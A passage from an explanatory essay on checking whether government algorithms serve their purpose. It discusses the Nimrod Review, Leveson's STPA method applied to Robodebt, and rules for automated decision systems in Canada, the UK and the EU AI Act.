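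Ofqual's evidence is quite good support for a different claim, that national results and the gaps between groups would be close to those of a normal year. An approver could have accepted that claim, but would then have had to ask what to do about individual students. The appeals process dealt mainly with the fourth step, which there was least reason to doubt.

### The Nimrod Review and Leveson's objection

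In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had recently prepared a safety case for the fleet. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave's report for the government, concluded that a careful safety case would have found the danger, which had been part of the design for decades. Haddon-Cave found that the people involved had treated the work as paperwork, largely because they assumed that an aircraft with such a long record was safe anyway. An independent adviser supported the project even though the safety case left many hazards unresolved. Having a separate assurer, as the Aqua Book requires, therefore does not guarantee a thorough review.

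Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in a 2011 paper that the format of safety cases encourages confirmation bias. People whose task is to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and give less weight to evidence that it isn't. Leveson thinks engineers should instead try to show that the system is unsafe.

Her own method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), does this in four steps. Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent and the conditions that could lead to them. Next, they map who controls what, and with what information. They then work out which actions could be harmful, and finally look for ways each harmful action could come about. The method suits divergence because it allows for accidents in which every part works as specified.

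Robodebt illustrates the third step. The loss is that people repay money they do not owe or keep money they owe. The action to examine is the Department of Human Services (DHS) issuing a debt notice. In STPA, an action can be harmful in four ways.

| Way | For a debt notice |
|---|---|
| DHS does not take the action | A person on benefit hides earnings in every second fortnight, but their average income is too low to produce a debt |
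| DHS takes the action | A person had no income while on benefit, but wages from earlier in the year produce a debt |
| DHS takes it too early or too late | The notice goes out before anyone has asked the employer for pay details, or years after the person threw away the payslips |
| DHS continues too long or stops too soon | DHS goes on collecting after the person proves that the amount is wrong |

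Each row can be turned into a requirement. The second becomes a requirement that DHS must not issue a notice without evidence of what the person earned in each fortnight. Averaging the tax office's annual figures violates this requirement, which is clear before anyone writes code. In the last step of the method, analysts would ask how the harmful notice could come about. One answer is that the system treated the person's silence as agreement with the tax office's figures.

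STPA's results also depend on which losses its users list. If officials had listed only unrecovered overpayments, they would have found the first row and probably missed the second. The method doesn't estimate how often anything will happen, so DHS could not have used it to predict whether wrong debts would number in the hundreds or the hundreds of thousands.

Defenders of assurance cases have answered Leveson mainly by making doubts part of the format. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute developed a version in which confidence in a claim grows only as the authors eliminate specific reasons to doubt it. Others point out that engineers have confirmation bias with or without a safety case, and that a written argument at least gives critics something to attack. Haddon-Cave also wanted to keep safety cases, but he wanted them to be short, easy to understand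 and written by the people who run the system, and he wanted to rename them "risk cases".

These are good answers, provided that someone with no stake in the system writes the doubts. The two advisers whom the Royal Statistical Society offered Ofqual in 2020 could have done this. Amsterdam's Participation Council raised doubts about welfare scoring that the city's own measures of bias did not cover. Such a critic can be useful without being right about everything, because the authors only have to answer each doubt in writing.

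### What governments have to do now

| | Status | Does it require a test of the specification against the purpose? |
|---|---|---|
| Aqua Book (UK) | Government guidance | It recommends checking fitness for purpose, without saying how |
| Directive on Automated Decision-Making (Canada) | Binding on most federal institutions | Partly, through outside reviewers and reports on results |
| Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (UK) | Compulsory for departments as a matter of policy | No |
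| AI Act (EU) | Law, with the relevant duties due in December 2027 | Partly, but against the purpose that the provider states |

Canada requires the most before a system launches. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* covers any system, tool or statistical model that federal officials use to make an administrative decision, so it would cover a calculation as simple as Robodebt's average. It also applies when a system only gives an officer a score or recommendation, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. *SCITUS* (2026), a paper on Canadian AI rules, gives 24 June 2026 as the deadline for existing systems to comply.

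The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* describes the questionnaire that departments complete first, which places a system on one of four impact levels. Under the 2023 text of the directive, a Level III system needs the approval of the department's most senior official, and a Level IV system needs that of the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers. Departments also have to consult their lawyers from the concept stage, test for unintended bias, and publish information on how well the system meets the programme's objectives. The publication requirement comes closest to checking whether the system serves its purpose, but most of the evidence for it arrives after launch.

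Under the questionnaire's rules, a department that doesn't know the answer to a question should choose the option with the lowest score. Level II starts at 44 points, which is 26% of the maximum of 169. Suppose a full set of answers would give a system 50 points. If the department doesn't know the answers that account for 10 of them, the system scores 40 and falls into Level I, where the directive requires no outside review. Not knowing the answers therefore reduces scrutiny, even though a department that has not looked into a system's effects needs it most.

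From Level II upwards, at least one outside expert has to review the system, and the department has to publish the review or a summary before launch. The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* asks reviewers to ensure that the model is "appropriate for its intended use", which is a test of fitness for purpose. However, reviewers are not expected to reproduce the system's outputs, so they could approve a model without tracing even one person's case through it. Adding a sentence to the guide that asks for ten worked cases would fix this.

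The Government of Canada amended its Directive on Automated Decision-Making in June 2025 to improve testing and monitoring and make senior officials more accountable, according to its *Progress on AI in government*. A November 2024 draft, *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, proposed that departments test for accuracy and record complaints, unexpected effects and cases where staff overrule the system. Such records would be a good source of difficult cases to test. But a lack of recorded overrides doesn't show that a system works well if staff have no power to overrule it, as was true of the nurses in Arkansas.

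Publishing a list of systems is less demanding. In November 2025 Canada released a register of 409 AI systems in 42 federal institutions. Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026), in *Bureaucratic Silences*, found that 86% of the systems were for internal use and that the entries gave little information about uncertainty, staff training or the judgement needed to operate them. They argue that this gives the public "visibility without contestability", meaning that readers learn a system exists but not enough to dispute what it does.

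The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard has a similar weakness, because it doesn't require particular tests. Under the standard, public bodies should publish a record of each tool that significantly influences decisions about the public, covering its purpose, data, risks, any tests and the people responsible for it. Readers of the record for the Department for Work and Pensions' benefit advances model, for instance, can't tell whether the model predicts fraud, suspicion or honest mistakes. The government made the standard compulsory for departments in February 2024, but the Public Accounts Committee reported the following year that only 33 records had appeared by January 2025, though more have followed.

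The EU's AI Act treats several uses in education and public benefits as high-risk, including evaluating students and deciding who is eligible for a benefit. Shumaker's *Council Gives Final Green Light to the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports that amendments adopted in June 2026 postpone the duties for these uses to 2 December 2027. Providers will then have to state what their data are supposed to measure, which could expose a bad proxy. They must also manage foreseeable risks to people's rights and test the system against measures that suit its intended purpose. Public bodies will have to assess whom a system could harm before using it.

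Under the Act, however, a system's intended purpose is the use its provider specifies. If a provider's documents describe a system as producing grades in line with earlier years, the provider could test it against that description and pass. The public body's assessment is the better safeguard because it starts with the people affected. Amsterdam's welfare model would probably have counted as high-risk, but the city ran the pilot that exposed its faults before the Act existed. The Act's definition of AI excludes systems that only apply rules written entirely by people, which would exempt Robodebt's averaging and perhaps the 2020 exam model.
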